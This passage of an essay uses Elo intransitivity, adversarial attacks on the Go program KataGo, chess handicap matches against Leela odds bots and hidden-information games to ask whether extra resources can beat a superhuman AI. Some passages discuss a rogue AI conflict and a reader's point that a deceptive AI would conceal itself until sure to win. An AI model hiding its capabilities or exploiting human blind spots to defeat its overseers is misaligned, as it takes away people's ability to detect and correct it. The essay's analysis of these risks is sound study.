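| C | 45% | 5% | – | 0.50 | 0 |

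A beats both B and C more often than not, and B beats C, so the true order is A, B, C. But B gains so many points against C that its Elo rating ends up 77 points above A's. That gap implies that B will win 61% of its games against A, but B wins only 45%.

Chaining rating gaps also gives the wrong forecast here. A beats B 55% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 35 points, and B beats C 95% of the time, which corresponds to 512. Adding the gaps puts A 546 points above C and predicts that A will beat C 96% of the time, but A actually wins only 55%.

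Extrapolation can also greatly understate the favourite's chances. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, imagine that A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52%, and A beats C 90%. The two small steps would suggest that A beats C about 57% of the time. If the pool contains ten copies of B, Elo's forecast is 63%, still far below 90%. So even when a very large chained gap seems unreliable, we cannot assume that the true gap is smaller.

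*Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity* (Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan, 2024) proves that whenever rating gaps are not additive, the final ratings depend on who plays whom. The proof uses schedules in which only one chain of games connects any two players. In the table above, A's rating ends up 546 points above C's if A and C each play only B, but 35 points above if B and C each play only A. The paper also proves that, for any fixed schedule that connects all the players, there is exactly one set of ratings at which no further change is expected. Stable ratings are therefore not evidence that the gaps between them correspond to the win probabilities given by the formula. A pool of humans and a pool of engines with only a few games between them have a schedule close to the kind used in the proof.

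Bertrand and colleagues propose giving each player two numbers, u and v, instead of one. The chance that player i beats player j then depends on uᵢvⱼ − vᵢuⱼ. If everyone has the same v, this reduces to Elo. If the v's differ, the model can describe the table above correctly and can also represent cycles. It predicted results better than Elo in their tests on records of real games, including chess and the strategy video game StarCraft II.

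### Cycles and the spinning top

In rock-paper-scissors, the simplest intransitive game, the three options beat one another in a cycle, so Elo gives them all the same rating and predicts a 50% chance of winning for every pairing.

Few games are as extreme as that, but nearly all have cycles. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) suggests a common shape, in which height represents general strength and width represents how many strategies at that strength beat one another in cycles. The spinning top is narrow at its base, because few strategies lose to everything, and wide in the middle, where players of similar strength have styles that counter each other. It narrows again towards perfect play.

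"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that the cycles among strategies of middling skill can be very long. The proof treats the early moves of a game as a code. Two Go programs could begin by placing stones on one half of the board in patterns that identify which strategy each is following, while either side can still win. They could then win or lose on purpose according to a prearranged table. If each player can send n bits this way, about 2^n strategies can produce any pattern of wins and losses, including a single cycle in which each strategy beats the next. Noughts and crosses has room for 5.58 bits, enough for 47 strategies. Go has room for at least 1,000 bits, so it contains a cycle at least 2^1000 strategies long.

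Nobody trying to win would play most of these strategies, and the proof does not cover the narrow top, for which the evidence is empirical. Czarnecki and colleagues found the shape in samples of strategies from nine games. *JiangJun* (2023), a study of xiangqi (Chinese chess), found it in games between people, with cycles becoming rarer at both high and low ratings. If the shape is general, ratings should become more trustworthy as players improve, which would make it easier to extrapolate to a superhuman player.

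### The attacks on KataGo

Wang and colleagues found a very large exception near the top of Go. They trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It played about a million games against fixed copies of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could consult KataGo's network to predict replies but could not see the network's weights. Its training used 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

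The first attacker got KataGo to end games too early, and a simple rule stopped it. The next led KataGo to form a ring of connected stones, then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only a move before the capture. This attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, enough to play well above human strength. With ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on good home hardware, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

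The attacker beats KataGo and KataGo beats human amateurs, yet those amateurs beat the attacker. The attacker's 97.3% score against KataGo corresponds to a gap of 623 points. Adding that gap to KataGo's chained rating would put the attacker more than 1,200 points above the best human.

People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned it from the attacker's games and, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Others have used it to beat several Go programs.

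KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of its games against a May 2023 version of KataGo using 4,096 visits. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The first was a longer course of the developers' own training. The second was nine rounds in which an attacker looked for weaknesses and KataGo learned to counter each attack. The third replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a transformer, in case the original design caused the blindness.

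| Defence | KataGo's visits per move | Best new attacker's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developers' training, to December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| Developers' training, to May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

The 91% came from a new trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. The other attackers all used variations on the ring, which people find similar and easy to counter. The defences did make attacks harder. The attacker that won 81% of its games against the nine-round version at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096, and reaching 42% with heavy search required training a different attacker.

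The attacks undermine the inference from a high average rating to near-certain victory over every opponent. KataGo remains far better than any human against opponents who are trying to play good Go. But a rating averages over the opponents in the pool, and until 2022 none of them played like the attackers. The attacks are also evidence against the idea that cycles have disappeared by the time a player is superhuman, although KataGo may be further from perfect play than its record against people suggests.

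The attackers could rehearse as often as they liked against a copy of their opponent that never changed, and these advantages might not carry over to a conflict with an AI. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack takes little computing power. In their nine-round contest, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to stop them, so an opponent that kept learning between games would be harder to attack. And an AI that could practise on good models of human behaviour might look for people's blind spots.

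### Winning with blind spots

Proponents can accept all of this, since they hold that a player, or an AI, can dominate without being perfect. The essay that rated Stockfish at 3700 supports this view with a position that a beginner can judge better than Stockfish can. In this position, which chess players call a fortress, White has extra pieces but cannot break through, and Black can move his king back and forth for the rest of the game. Stockfish evaluates the position as winning for White until its search reaches the draw under the fifty-move rule, which applies once each side has made fifty moves without a capture or pawn move. Leela Chess Zero, an engine that relies more on a neural network, does no better.

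Stockfish's developers could probably fix the flaw, but fortresses are so rare that a fix has not been worth the added complexity. The essay's author recalls only one position, from a puzzle, in which he and a friend out-analysed the engine. It took them hours, and Stockfish would still easily beat either of them in a game.

The reply works for Stockfish because its opponents can rarely steer a game into a fortress, and gain only a draw if they do. KataGo's blind spot looked just as absurd to humans, but an opponent who knew about it could steer almost every game into it and win. A weakness matters more when the weaker side can find it and force play towards it. As far as Wang and colleagues know, none of the enthusiasts and professionals who had used KataGo since 2019 had exploited this blind spot before a machine found it.

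## How much extra material cancels a skill advantage

A weaker player who starts with extra pieces will win some games, and those wins can be used to measure a skill gap that can't be measured from level games. For centuries, stronger chess players have given such handicaps by removing a knight, rook or queen from their own side before the first move.

A handicap can be counted in rating points. Suppose an engine rated R, playing without a knight, scores 50% against people rated B. B is then the break-even rating for that engine, handicap and time limit, and the knight is worth

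H = R − B

points. To forecast a person's score against the engine without its knight, B takes the place of the engine's rating in the Elo formula.

Unlike the break-even rating, which comes directly from games between people and the engine, H depends on a chain of ratings because R comes from games between engines.

If a pawn's worth of material always equalled the same number of rating points, dividing a rating gap by that number would give the amount of material that cancels it. The writer who would bet his life savings on AlphaZero against all the world's grandmasters reasons this way, using a figure of about 200 points per pawn from the American grandmaster Larry Kaufman and a rating of about 3500 for AlphaZero. He reckons that AlphaZero would play at about 1500 without its queen, so a grandmaster rated 2500 should beat it reliably. A lead of 1,000 points gives an expected score of 99.7%.

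### The changing value of a knight

In a passage that titotal quotes, Kaufman gives different estimates of a knight's worth for different levels of play.

| Player giving the knight | Break-even opponent | Value of the knight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 3400 (an engine) | About 2400 | About 1,000 points |
| 2400 (Kaufman himself) | 1800 | 600 |
| 1800 | 1400 | 400 |
| 1400 | 1100 | 300 |
| 1100 | 900 | 200 |
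| An average eight-year-old | Almost an equal | About 50 |

Kaufman's explanation is that weaker players are more likely to lose a piece or more by blundering. A master who starts a knight ahead will usually stay ahead, while two eight-year-olds may each lose several pieces in a game. Titotal adds that a player has to know the game well enough to use extra material. As a child, he often lost to his father even after his father gave up a queen.

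The table also implies that the engine can give a knight to a player rated 2400, who can give one to a player rated 1800, and so on down to 1100. If these handicaps simply added up, a player rated 1100 would need four extra knights to score 50% against the engine. A knight is usually counted as three pawns, so that is 12 pawns' worth of material.

### Titotal against Stockfish

Titotal, whose rating is about 1100, needed only half of that. He played Stockfish 14 on the chess website Lichess after removing some of the program's pieces. He used the site's highest setting, which allowed the program one second of calculation.

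| Stockfish plays without | Titotal's extra material | His results | His win rate | Rating that would do as well on level terms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Queen | 30% | 9 wins in 10 games | about 90% | about 3900 |
| Two bishops | 18% | lost, won, lost, won | about 50% | about 3549 |
| Rook | 14% | about 50 games before his first win | about 2% | about 2750 |

He also tried a few games with an extra knight and lost them all badly. The two-bishop result comes from very few games, but the queen result is hard to explain by luck, because the rating formula implies he had almost no chance with equal material.

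He tried to avoid gross blunders and exchange pieces whenever he could. He started with 39 points of material against Stockfish's 30. Exchanging all the bishops and knights would leave 27 against 18, increasing his advantage from 30% to 50%. Exchanges also left Stockfish fewer pieces to set traps with.

The extra rook was much less useful than two bishops, although it is worth only one point less by the usual count. A rook starts in the corner and seldom does much before the endgame. Titotal therefore played the opening on nearly equal terms, and Stockfish had usually won back most of the material by the time his extra rook came into play.

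Titotal concludes from these games that there is always some imbalance of resources that no amount of intelligence can overcome. He replied to Miles's comparison with an amateur facing a grandmaster by saying he could beat Stockfish: "All I need is an extra queen." He argues that if people discovered a rogue AI early, it might have a huge advantage in intelligence while they had one in resources. It might still depend on them for electricity and servers, and face the world's combined armies. He also suggests that a less intelligent AI under human control might defeat a much more intelligent rogue AI with fewer resources.

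He concedes that we can infer very little from the experiment about what would be equivalent to an extra queen in such a conflict. Having 30% more people would be far too small an advantage, since generals have won battles while heavily outnumbered. Secrets, new technology and betrayal would also favour the more intelligent side.

Readers of his post raised further doubts. One pointed out that an AI that had absorbed most of the world's information would also have an advantage in knowledge, and might act so fast that people had no time to think. Another argued that detecting a deceptive AI is already a contest of intelligence, and that a capable AI would not show itself until it was sure to win. If so, people might never fight while they still had the extra material. A third brought up strategy video games, where designers often give the computer player extra resources at higher difficulty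 settings and good human players still beat it.

### An opponent that expects perfect replies

A different objection is that Stockfish picks moves as if its opponent will find the best replies. If it starts without a queen, every move loses against those replies, so it has little basis for choosing the move that a human would find hardest to answer. It may even exchange pieces and make the opponent's win simpler. Titotal had partly noticed this. He thought a grandmaster might do better than Stockfish when playing without a rook, because a grandmaster could choose traps to suit a particular opponent.

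A volunteer group has since built versions of Leela Chess Zero, a neural-network engine, specifically to play with less material than their opponents, and anyone can play them on Lichess. One player, rated about 2100 there for fast games, was given an extra rook against Stockfish 16 and won on the first attempt. Given an extra queen against the Leela bot, with one minute plus one second per move for each side, the same player needed more than 50 games to win once.

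The group began with a setting called contempt, which makes the engine evaluate positions as if its opponent were weaker. Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* reported that the first bot to play without a queen had a Lichess rating of about 1800 in games of medium length. Titotal's Lichess rating was 1600, so his expected score against it would have been about 24%, compared with his 90% against Stockfish. By December 2024, the queen bot was performing at 2000 to 2700, depending on the time limit, according to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024). At the low end of that range, his expected score would be 9%.

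Even with contempt, the ordinary networks played worse as more pieces were removed, especially bishops. They evaluated some positions as though the bishops were still on the board and did not account for the pawn weaknesses caused by the missing bishops. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes the remedy, which was to train a network on games in which Leela played without a knight against a program that imitated strong human players.

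In *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, a discussion that Kaufman started, group member Kolby McGowan explained that in the training games Leela always plays the side with missing pieces, and a network trained on human games always plays the other. The new network therefore learns to predict good handicap play for one colour and human play for the other, including the moves that humans tend to miss. Kaufman says the group has used between 100,000 and 500,000 games for each network. Training from scratch would take millions of games, so they start from a strong Leela network.

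### Search-contempt

A better network did not fix a problem in Leela's search. Leela searches much as KataGo does, adding one position, or node, to a tree of continuations with each visit. For each move at a node, it adds the average value of the positions found so far after that move to a bonus, which is larger for moves that the network favours but the search has not visited much. It then follows the move with the highest total. Leela normally does this for both players, so the longer it searches, the better the replies it finds for its opponent.

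A long search harms an engine that is playing with pieces missing. A trap looks promising at first, but the engine then finds the correct reply and abandons the trap, although a human opponent might well have fallen into it. Joshi's *Search-contempt* (2025) measured this effect in games without a queen against a fixed opponent and tested a way to avoid it.

| Nodes searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search-contempt |
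| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

Search-contempt leaves the search of Leela's own moves unchanged. At each of the opponent's positions, the search runs normally until it has made a set number of visits, N. It then freezes the counts. If n of those N visits went to a particular reply, every later visit chooses that reply with probability

P(reply) = n / N

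Suppose N is 10, and 6 of the first 10 visits go to a natural-looking blunder and 4 to the correct reply. An ordinary search would soon send nearly all its visits to the correct reply. Search-contempt keeps choosing the blunder 60% of the time, however long it runs, while Leela's own play keeps improving. Leela therefore plays as if its opponent saw only about as much as a short search does.

If we treat the win percentages as expected scores, the improvement from the best ordinary setting to the best new one is about 370 points. Joshi puts the gain against people online at about 150, which is probably the better guide to human opponents. The method can also lead to unsound moves, because the engine counts on blunders. McGowan says the group later made part of the search an ordinary one to prevent most of these errors.

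The bots also avoid the exchanges that titotal was looking for. One forum user suggested that avoiding them works only because humans fall for tricks. Grandmaster Kaufman disagrees in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025), because trailing 9 to 8 in material is better than trailing 5 to 4 against any opponent. He concedes that the bots' advantage over normal engines is probably smaller against a traditional engine.

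### Matches with a knight missing

Most of the evidence about these bots comes from the people who make them. Kaufman runs them on his home computers, tunes their settings, chooses which networks to use and calculates many of the performance ratings. A performance rating is the average rating of the opponents plus the rating gap implied by the score, so it estimates the break-even rating. Anyone can check the games on Lichess, but the break-even ratings depend partly on judgement.

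The table gives the main results. In the time limits, 3+2 means three minutes for the whole game plus two seconds for every move.

| Date | Human side | Leela plays without | Time limit | Human score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2024 | David Navara | Knight | Mostly 3+2 | 7 out of 10 |
| 2024 | Aleksandr Lenderman | Knight | 15+10 | 3 out of 18 |
| December 2024 | Awonder Liang | Knight | 3+2 and slower | 4.5 out of 14 |
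| January 2025 | Joel Benjamin | Knight | 60+30 | 4.5 out of 8 |
| May 2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | Knight | 3+2 | 2 out of 16 |
| Mid-2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | Rook | 3+2 | 4.5 out of 14 |
| November 2025 | 17 players in Jerusalem | Rook | 90+30 | 9 out of 31 |
| March 2026 | Jeffery Xiong | Queen, in return for a knight | 3+1 | 20 out of 34 |

Navara played the first version, an ordinary network with contempt. In *GM David Navara* (2024), Sadler, a grandmaster who commentated on the match, traces it to the contempt feature. Nine months later Liang, whose rating was almost the same as Navara's, played the specialised network. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports that Liang lost six and drew four of his ten games at 3+2. The drop from Navara's 70% to Liang's 32% corresponds to about 280 rating points, but this figure is rough because the two matches were short and used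 mixed time limits. Lenderman's match was unofficial. In three earlier knight-handicap matches against grandmasters, the engine Komodo Dragon won 3 games, drew 8 and lost 10 in total, according to Marcogio9.

Benjamin played the first exhibition match with a knight missing at a classical time limit, meaning an hour or more per player. He was 60 years old, had a FIDE rating of 2473, and had advised IBM when its computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Leela searched 20,000 nodes per move and replied almost instantly. One international master had thought Leela very unlikely to win even one game.

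According to the Vietnamese news site VnExpress, Benjamin won the first two games by locking the pawns together, a kind of position that has long troubled engines. In the fourth he had a winning advantage but repeated moves for a draw. In the fifth he overlooked a move, lost a piece and then lost the game. He played safely after that and won the match by one point. His score corresponds to a break-even rating of about 2430. The result may understate his advantage on the board, because he took draws in several games where he had extra material in order to protect his match result.

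Nakamura did much worse at fast chess. *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (Kaufman, 2025) reports that he won one game, drew two and lost 13, including ten in a row. He had planned to play three games but kept going in the hope of a second win. His score of 12.5% was still better than that of other players from the world's top 50, who had scored 4% in 80 games against the same version without winning any. Kaufman thought a rook would be the right handicap for Nakamura at that speed.

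Nakamura then tried the larger handicap and lost 9.5 to 4.5, even though he had the first move in eight of the 14 games. Kaufman reports that Nakamura had expected the extra material to make more of a difference and was surprised to lose. Better hardware probably helped the bot a little. The change in Nakamura's score corresponds to about 210 points, part of which came from moving first. He also drew a match against the queen bot at an even faster speed.

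### A rook in Jerusalem

On 29 November 2025, 19 strong players at the Jerusalem chess club tested whether a master with an extra rook is certain to beat any engine in a long game, as people would have said for decades. They played for prize money, under supervision that ruled out cheating, and had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds per move. The engine, Leela, moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once on a home computer.

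Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5 of the 31 games it played without a rook. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* puts its performance rating at 2321, against opponents whose average rating was 2166. Against the nine players with master titles, it won nine games, drew five and lost three, a performance rating of 2417. The overall rating may be lower because the bot tends to allow early draws by repetition when the opening goes badly, and weaker players accept these draws while stronger ones play on. Twelve of the 17 players were between 12 and 23 years old, and improving juniors are often stronger than their ratings.

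The winners simplified into winning endgames. Those who lost had mostly missed deep tactics in complicated positions, which players of their strength can usually find given enough time. Lichess rates the accuracy of each player's moves by comparing them with an engine's. Every winner scored at least 97%, while some players lost with as much as 92%. The threshold is partly built into the measure, because a player who starts with a winning position and wins cannot have lost much of the advantage along the way. But the losses show that a rook's advantage is not enough to offset ordinary master-level mistakes.

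In a few games with other handicaps, Leela won both games it played without a knight, one of them against the highest-rated player (2463). Without two knights, it won one game, drew three and lost one. From these and earlier results, the Leela Chess Zero project estimates that the break-even rating in classical chess is about 2400 for a rook and 2600 for a knight. The knight figure is higher than Benjamin's match implied ten months earlier, before the project added search-contempt.

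According to the same account, the usual piece values suit the endgame, but the values are different at the start of the game. If the pawn in front of the king's bishop is worth 1, a knight is then worth about 3, a bishop 3.5, a rook 4 and a queen 8. This makes two bishops worth 7 against the rook's 4, which fits titotal's results much better than the usual 6 against 5.

### Queen for knight

In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player who could beat a bot that gave up its queen and took only a knight in return. To win, a player had to score more than half the points over 30 consecutive games within 16 hours. The bot scored over 86% in its first 300 games against strong masters, played with no more than three minutes per player or a similar limit. Kaufman then allowed an extra second per move.

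Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at the new limit. Only Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster with a FIDE blitz rating above 2700, beat the bot overall, by 20 points to 14. The next best, the international master Felix Xie, lost by 32 to 25. The bot performed at about 2580 on FIDE's blitz scale, but most players rated above that scored less than half the points against it. The bot had no network of its own and used one trained for a missing rook.

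The prize rules may have lowered some players' scores, because draws did little to help them win the money. Draws were fairly easy to get, since the bot generally allowed repetition when it was far behind. Practice also helped. Xiong lost more games than he won on his first day, and he credited his success partly to playing many one-minute games against the queen bots.

The next challenge opened on 21 March 2026, with Leela playing without both knights and each player having three minutes. The Leela Chess Zero team expected that winning would again require a world-elite player. Kacper Drozdowski, who had failed in the first contest, had already beaten the bot convincingly at two-knight odds in test games with an extra second per move.

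### What the clock does

An extra second per move matters because games against these bots are long. People needed more than 70 moves on average to win with queen for knight. Three minutes spread over 70 moves is about 2.6 seconds a move, and an added second makes it 3.6, nearly 40% more. At the Jerusalem time limit, a player would have 107 seconds for each of 70 moves. The bot moves quickly whatever the limit, so extra time mainly helps the person, who can spot more of the bot's traps.

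At 3+2, the rook bot won 39 games, drew 11 and lost 9 against players in the world's top 50, for a performance rating of 2909. Leela Chess Zero subtracts the Jerusalem figure of 2321 and concludes that the longer limit in Jerusalem is worth about 600 points to people, compared with around 500 in ordinary chess. But the subtraction compares elite grandmasters with a much weaker field. If we count only the titled players in Jerusalem, the difference falls to 492, so it is uncertain whether extra time helps people more in handicap games than in ordinary chess. A time effect of around 500 points is better supported, and it is larger than the difference between a knight and a rook that Nakamura's matches suggest.

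Christopher Whittington, who has written chess programs since 1980, objects that fast games prove nothing because people make simple oversights in them. Kaufman replies in *Queen for Knight challenge* (2026) that strong players seldom agree to long games for small prizes, and that cheating is harder to detect in long games. He accepts that the bots' ratings would be several hundred points lower in long games. But he doubts that oversights explain all of the human players' losses, since many players get into time trouble under pressure or lose their advantage through a series of small errors. When the bot is a full queen down, it usually does need its opponent to make a fairly obvious blunder.

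Either time limit could be the better comparison for a conflict with an AI. If the AI thought thousands of times faster than people, the conflict would be something like a blitz game for them. But people would have more time to think if the conflict depended on building factories or moving armies.

### The price of a pawn

These results can be used to test the figure of 200 points per pawn. VnExpress puts ordinary Leela's strength at more than 3600. The predictions below start from 3600 and subtract 200 points for each pawn's worth of missing material, using the usual piece values.

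| Leela plays without | Time limit | Predicted break-even rating | Reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knight | Classical | 3000 | about 2600 |
| Rook | Classical | 2600 | about 2400 |
| Two knights | Classical | 2400 | about 2000 |
| Rook | 3+2 | 2600 | about 2900 |
| Queen, in return for a knight | 3+1 | 2400 | about 2600 |
| Queen | Blitz | 1800 | about 2400 |

The figure for two knights is the least certain, because the Leela Chess Zero project raised it from a measured 1743 to allow for underrated juniors. Even so, material consistently helped people more than predicted in classical games and less than predicted in blitz. Starting from 3500 or 3700 instead would not change this pattern.

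The prediction about a grandmaster and a missing queen fails in blitz. At a break-even rating of 2400, a grandmaster rated 2500 would have an expected score of 64%, far below the predicted 99.7%. In a game lasting several hours, he would probably still win easily, since two knights already bring the break-even rating down to around 2000.

In 2024 the Leela Chess Zero project gave a much lower estimate of roughly 70 rating points per pawn's worth of material. The estimate was meant for comparing one handicap with another, and it cannot be right for the whole difference between a full set of pieces and a handicap. At that rate, a missing queen would lower the bot's rating by only 630 points, to nearly 3000, which is above the performance of 2000 to 2700 given on the same page. The first missing piece may lower the rating far more than later ones, or ordinary Leela's rating, which comes from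 games between engines, may exaggerate its lead over people. Even for comparing handicaps the estimate looks low, since going from a missing rook to a missing queen in blitz lowers the rating by about 500 points, or more than 110 per pawn.

### Enough material, but more than expected

At every skill level tested, some amount of extra material has been enough to beat a stronger opponent. Benjamin needed an extra knight and an hour on the clock, and Xiong needed the advantage of a queen for a knight. A near-beginner who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games took about nine attempts to beat a Leela bot that started without its bishops and knights. These results support titotal's claim that a large enough advantage in resources can defeat a far more skilful opponent, at least when the resources are on the board from the start and the opponent cannot add to its own.

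Even people who knew chess well misjudged how much extra material would be enough. Nakamura expected an extra rook to help him more than it did, and Kaufman had thought a rook was the right handicap for him. According to Leela Chess Zero, nobody imagined when the project began that people would need nearly the strength of an international master to break even in blitz against a bot without a queen. Titotal's estimate of the material he needed was accurate for Stockfish but far too low for an engine trained to exploit human mistakes.

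Much of the improvement came from modelling the opponent. The builders took an engine that was already superhuman, trained it on games against imitations of people, and changed its search to keep accounting for human errors. Someone who had measured the necessary handicap against the earlier engine could not have predicted this improvement from its rating. An AI in conflict with people could gain a similar advantage by learning from records of their behaviour, and people who relied on experience with earlier systems might then overestimate how much their extra resources protected them.

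## Hidden information, chance and repeated stakes

Chess and Go have no dice, and both players can see the whole board. In games with dice, cards or concealed pieces, even the strongest players lose more often. How much this helps the weaker side depends on how many rounds the two sides play and how serious a single loss is.

### Measuring luck by the spread of ratings

Suppose two chess players let a coin decide a share q of their games and play out the rest. If the favourite's expected score in a real game is E, his expected score overall is

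E′ = (1 − q) × E + q/2

When the coin decides half the games, E′ cannot exceed 0.75, which corresponds to a rating gap of 191 points. Although the favourite is as skilful as before, a gap of 400 points in ordinary chess shrinks to 151 in this mixed game, and a gap of 800 shrinks to 186.

The economists Duersch, Lambrecht and Oechssler use a game like this, which they call 50%-chess, as a benchmark. They argue that the wider the spread of players' ratings, the more a game depends on skill. If a game's spread is narrower than that of 50%-chess, they class it as mainly a game of chance, which matters to courts deciding whether gambling laws apply. *ELO System for Skat and Other Games of Chance* (2021) reports that most popular online games, including poker, fall below this benchmark, as does the German card game skat.

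Ludo is a race game in which dice determine how far the counters move. In *Empirical parameterization of the Elo Rating System* (2025), the middle 80% of Ludo players have ratings between 977 and 1216. If these ratings use the same scale as chess ratings, a player at the top of that range would score only about 80% against one at the bottom.

Bill Robertie, a former world backgammon champion, proposed counting steps of skill instead. The first step goes from the best player to someone who loses to him about three times in four, the second from that person to someone who loses to them about as often, and so on down to the beginners. Each step is worth 191 Elo points. The Ludo ratings run from 776 to 1452, which is about three and a half steps. The gap between a chess rating of 1000 on FIDE's old scale and Carlsen's record is nearly ten steps.

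Both measures depend on who plays. A narrow spread may be due to luck, but it may also arise because the game is as simple as noughts and crosses, or because nobody plays it well yet. In the last case, a machine could still open up a large gap.

### Why the better player has to lose some rounds

A good chess move usually stays good even if the opponent knows it is coming, but that changes when players choose in secret. Suppose an attacker picks one of two gates while a defender picks one to guard, and neither sees the other's choice. The table gives the attacker's chance of getting through.

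| | Unguarded gate | Guarded gate | Gate chosen at random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong attacker | 100% | 40% | 70% |
| Weak attacker | 80% | 20% | 50% |

If the strong attacker always goes left, the defender will learn to guard the left gate, and the attacker will succeed only 40% of the time. A weak attacker who chooses at random does better than that. If the strong attacker also chooses at random, he succeeds 70% of the time whatever the defender does.

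A mixed strategy is a plan that chooses moves with set probabilities. Two plans form a Nash equilibrium if neither side can do better by changing its plan alone. In this example, both sides choose gates at random, and the strong attacker fails three times in ten. Thinking harder won't help him unless he can work out where the guard is.

Equilibrium play also does little to punish weak opponents. Someone who plays rock, paper and scissors equally often will break even in the long run against anybody, including an opponent who always plays rock.

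Zhang and Sandholm (2025) built Obscuro, a program that plays Fog of War chess, and describe it in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*. In this game, players see only the squares their own pieces can move to. They get no warning of check, and they win by capturing the king. Obscuro keeps a list of every position consistent with what it has seen, usually up to about a million. It samples a few hundred of them, builds a tree of possible continuations and looks for an approximate equilibrium.

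Zhang and Sandholm point out that even a perfect equilibrium player should occasionally lose to an opponent who moves at random. In the opening, Obscuro very rarely leaves its king open to a queen attack that it can't see. A random opponent might stumble on that attack, though none did in 1,000 games.

Too much randomness is also harmful. Obscuro randomizes among at most three moves, and only when it evaluates doing so as safe. Otherwise it plays a single move. It scored 70% against a version of itself that randomized more freely.

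### Poker

In 2017 the program Libratus, built by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm at Carnegie Mellon University, beat four leading professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. It won an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand across 120,000 hands. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open each hand. A player could lose 200 big blinds in a single hand, so such a small edge is very hard to notice.

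If we assume that results typically vary by about 15 big blinds from hand to hand, Libratus would come out ahead in 50.4% of single hands. Its chance of being ahead would be 62% after 1,000 hands, 84% after 10,000, and above 99.9% after all 120,000.

Pluribus, a later program by the same researchers, faced five professionals at a time in its main experiment. Over 10,000 hands, it won about 0.048 big blinds per hand. The standard error was 0.025, even after Brown and Sandholm used a statistical method to remove much of the luck, so the evidence for Pluribus is weaker than for Libratus.

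### Stratego and other games with hidden forces

In the board game Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, including a flag that the opponent tries to capture. A piece's rank stays hidden until that piece fights. Each player has more than 10^33 possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 possible starting hands in hold'em.

DeepMind's program DeepNash learned Stratego by playing against itself, without searching ahead. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) claimed that the program had reached human expert level. DeepNash won 42 of 50 games on the website Gravon, and DeepMind (2022) claimed that it ranked among the site's all-time top three.

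*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) discounts that result because most strong players had left Gravon by then, and DeepNash's opponents didn't know they were facing a program or that its strategy never changed. At the 2023 Stratego World Championship, DeepNash won 19 games and lost 9, and most of the highest-ranked players it met beat it. Sokota and colleagues were presenting a rival program, but the 2023 results support their criticism.

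Their program, Ataraxos, does search ahead. One neural network predicts the opponent's hidden pieces, and another plays out each candidate move under many of these predictions. Training cost less than $8,000, compared with an estimated $3 million to $4.5 million for DeepNash. In July 2025 Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and lost one. It then won 38 of 40 games against visitors to that year's world championship. *Nature* published the work in its 1 October 2026 issue, according to Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego*.

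Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, report a similar success in a fast online war game. Players expand across a grid and see only their own territory and the cells next to it, though a scoreboard shows each side's total army and land. The game has no randomness after it generates the map. The program trained for seven days on four graphics processors and came first in all ten weekly rankings during the two months it played in public.

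The table gives each program's record against the strongest people it faced. Barrage is a shorter form of Stratego with eight pieces a side.

| Program and game | Human opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost | Score | Implied rating gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ataraxos, Stratego | Niemeijer | 15 | 4 | 1 | 85% | 301 |
| Obscuro, Fog of War chess | Top-ranked player | 16 | 0 | 4 | 80% | 241 |
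| Generals.io program | Mithraaaa | 189 | 0 | 67 | 74% | 180 |
| Ataraxos with search, Barrage | Niemeijer | 31 | 5 | 14 | 67% | 123 |
| Generals.io program | shimatetsu | 32 | 0 | 18 | 64% | 100 |

These gaps are far smaller than Stockfish's estimated lead of more than 800 points over Carlsen. Some of the difference must come from hidden information. Max Roelofs, three times runner-up at the Stratego world championship, told Sokota and colleagues that margins between top players are very small because everyone has to take risks. But these programs are also new and mostly cheap, while people have been improving chess engines for decades. We can't tell from these results how large the gaps could become.

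The estimates are also rough. The record against shimatetsu is consistent with a true win rate as low as 51%. Straka and colleagues calculated ratings for everyone on the Generals.io ladder, using different numbers of recent games. When they used about the last 40 games, there was a 0.3% chance that any of the more than 14,000 other players had a rating as high as the program's. The chance rose to 25% when they used about ten games.

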